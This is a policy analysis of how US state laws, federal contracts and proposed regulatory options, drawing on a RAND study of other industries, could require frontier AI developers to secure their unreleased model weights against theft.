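State laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same words to require large frontier developers to publish a framework covering their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate, 2026; Illinois General Assembly). "Unreleased" presumably means unpublished, which would include the weights of a model that customers can use only through the developer's service. All three laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

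California also requires the company to follow its own framework. A developer that promises SL4 and delivers SL3 therefore breaks the law, even though its security is stronger than that of a developer that promises SL2 and delivers it. This requirement makes existing promises more credible, since the Attorney General can sue over a false one, but it also gives developers a legal reason to remove ambitious promises or avoid making new ones. Anthropic moved SL4 from its plans to its recommendations eight weeks after the law took effect, but its main stated reason was competition, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

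A theft of weights can also fall outside the reporting rules. In California and New York, a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly for espionage, the developer would probably not have to tell either state. An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have counted a theft that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. The narrower definition makes other developers even less likely to learn from a theft.

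Illinois adds the most useful check, a yearly audit by an independent third party. Neither California nor New York has anything like it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will confirm whether companies comply with "their own standards". Such an audit could find a control that a company lists but has accidentally turned off, but it would not test whether the control could stop a nation-state attacker. The framework requirement itself does not begin until January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

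New York is the most likely of the three to set a real minimum. Its Department of Financial Services has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act gives the department broad power to write further rules, which California did not give its own agency. A separate bill would require the department to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks. The bill was in committee in May 2026, according to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026).

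### Federal contracts and the threat to state law

A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. The administration has also called on Congress to override state laws on AI development. Developers could therefore be freed from even the duty to describe their security before any federal duty replaces it.

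The US government already imposes security rules through its contracts, and Mitch and colleagues describe three sets. Defence contractors must protect sensitive defence information, companies with access to classified information must follow detailed handling procedures, and cloud companies need authorisation before federal agencies use their services. These rules protect the government's own data and don't cover the commercial copies of a model.

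The defence policy act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, comes closer to protecting weights. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering theft, tampering and insider threats, and to add it to its contracting rules. The framework could eventually oblige developers to meet a set level of security. But it binds them only through contracts, and a developer that finds the terms too expensive can decline to sell to the military.

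The Commerce Department intervened far more forcefully in June 2026, but it restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models and did not tell the company how to store the weights.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues looked at how the United States has made other industries protect dangerous or sensitive things. They list eight sets of rules, covering nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and two kinds of government contractor. They compared the rules using published research, official audits and their own interviews with experts.

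The electric grid shows how long voluntary rules can last. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the industry set up a body to write voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after an even larger blackout in 2003, partly because the industry body had asked for the power to punish companies that ignored them. The chemical rules, by contrast, were preventive. One motive for them was that more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site.

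According to the study, a set of rules needs four things: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that fall short. Most of the failures it describes involve the checks. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found contractors without multifactor authentication, a basic measure that RAND includes in its lower security levels. Many contractors now need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.

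Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to check compliance with payment-card rules missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health-records rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. Frontier AI would need fewer investigators. The European Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under its strictest duties, so a regulator with 60 good investigators could assign several to each company.

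Rules also go out of date. The government went more than ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority to enforce the chemical rules expired in 2023. A list of AI security measures would probably go out of date much faster.

These lessons are more about compliance than security. Little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies became, so the study could not conclude which approach protects best. It also included few current employees of AI developers, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration in early 2025.

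### Four options for AI developers

RAND's study draws four options from these lessons and rates each by judgement. The strictest is a new law requiring developers of high-risk models to register them, submit a security plan for approval and accept inspections. Government hackers would test the defences, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. The study rates the security this law would likely achieve as high, because no other option carries enough authority to require protection against state attackers. But the law would also burden the industry most.

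Under the second option, federal agencies would buy only from developers that met a security standard. The study rates this medium because developers could opt out. The third option is a certificate from an industry body, which the study rates medium-low because members might agree on easy standards to keep everyone in. The last is voluntary cooperation with the government, which it rates low. The study does not choose among the options, but argues that the choice should depend on how dangerous officials think the models are and whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect them.

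The strictest option could help in cases like the earlier example of two developers with similar models. Strong protection cost each developer $3 billion, but going first reduced its own expected losses by only $2 billion, so neither acted. A law that made both act would leave each $3.5 billion better off than if neither did. Companies might even welcome such a law, as the electricity industry's standards body did.

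California's fines are too small to produce this result. A developer in the example needs another $1 billion of incentive to go first, a thousand times the state's maximum fine for one violation. A European fine could be large enough, but Europe would first have to require that level of protection. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, which would be enough incentive if the developer thought the fine at least two-thirds likely.

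### The objections to mandatory levels

Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, wants the companies to be required to do much more, and Stein-Perlman's criticism of the voluntary frameworks supports her view. The usual objections are that such rules overwhelm small companies, encourage box-ticking and help foreign competitors.

Good evidence from other fields supports the objection that security rules shut out small companies. Mitch and colleagues report that many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told officials and researchers that such rules kept them out of defence work. But the objection is weak when applied to frontier developers, which spend billions on computing power, as long as the law keeps a high revenue threshold.

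Box-ticking is harder to avoid. One expert told RAND that companies under rigid rules may assume they are secure once they have completed every item. Flexible rules avoid this by setting a required result and letting companies choose the method, but a regulator must then judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Payment-card rules and the European Code combine the two approaches by listing measures and allowing equivalents. Where the goal is protection against states, the best safeguard against box-ticking is probably regular attacks by skilled testers, because a company cannot pass those with paperwork alone.

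The objection about foreign competitors is the most serious. If a third developer with an equally good model is outside the law and stays weakly protected, moving the other two from weak to strong protection only lowers the probability that a thief gets at least one model from 0.94 to 0.68. Each of the two saves about $2.6 billion in expected losses but pays $3 billion for protection and delay, so both are worse off. The law could still be worth having for the public, whose losses these figures leave out, but the companies would have a fair complaint. A lawmaker could answer part of it by paying for some of the security or by applying the law to every developer that sells in a large market.

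*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) took a middle position. It proposed that the United States require large developers to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" and proportionate to the harm a theft could do. Developers would have to test their defences regularly and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt, which would close the gap in the state laws. Anthropic opposed overriding those laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong.

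The proposal sets no security level, although four months earlier Anthropic had recommended that the industry protect some models at about SL4. The penalties it lists are for failing to test models, publish a framework or report incidents, and for making false statements. A developer that admitted to having weak security might therefore face no penalty for it, unless the agency could show that the developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The proposal is stricter about insiders than Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard.

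### The case for help from intelligence agencies

A law could require SL5, but RAND thinks developers would probably need government help to reach it. For example, if an American agency learned that a foreign intelligence service had found a flaw in a particular chip, it could warn every developer that used the chip. A private security team could not learn of the foreign service's discovery from its own records.

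RAND's governance study suggests that the government help developers by sharing intelligence, having government hackers test their security, and giving them access to its programmes for vetting staff. Anthropic's proposal supports trials of the hacker testing. This help would reduce the cost of protection for companies that could not otherwise justify it.

Agencies may share too little information, or share it too late, because a leaked warning can reveal how they got it. An agency that discovers an unknown software flaw may also want to keep it secret for its own spying. Developers that share security information with agencies would be giving government hackers detailed knowledge of where their most valuable systems are weak.

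Help alone may also achieve little, which is why the study rates voluntary cooperation lowest. The arrangement for classified contractors is a better model. They accept inspections in return for access to valuable government work, and they lose that access if they stop complying. The government could offer developers threat intelligence and vetting on similar terms if they commit to SL4 by a certain date. That would appeal most to companies that already want strong security.

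### Whether any rule has raised a developer's security

No frontier developer is publicly known to have strengthened its weight security because of one of these rules. The nearest case is OpenAI, whose May 2026 compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is firmer about weight security than its 2025 framework. But OpenAI described the protections in the new document as already in place. The laws may have led the company to add those protections or only to document them.

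The rules also follow what companies were already doing, which makes their effect hard to detect. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with practices that leading companies had adopted by choice. Where the two match, companies that already follow the practice can comply without changing anything. Such a rule does not make the leading companies do more, but it can stop a company from quietly dropping a measure and bring slower companies up to the usual standard.

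Anthropic's largest known security efforts, the hardening in spring 2026 and the training delay that November, came after California's SB 53 took effect. SB 53 would not have required either, and Anthropic did not name any law among its reasons for them. The European Commission has been able to enforce the European duties for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply yet.
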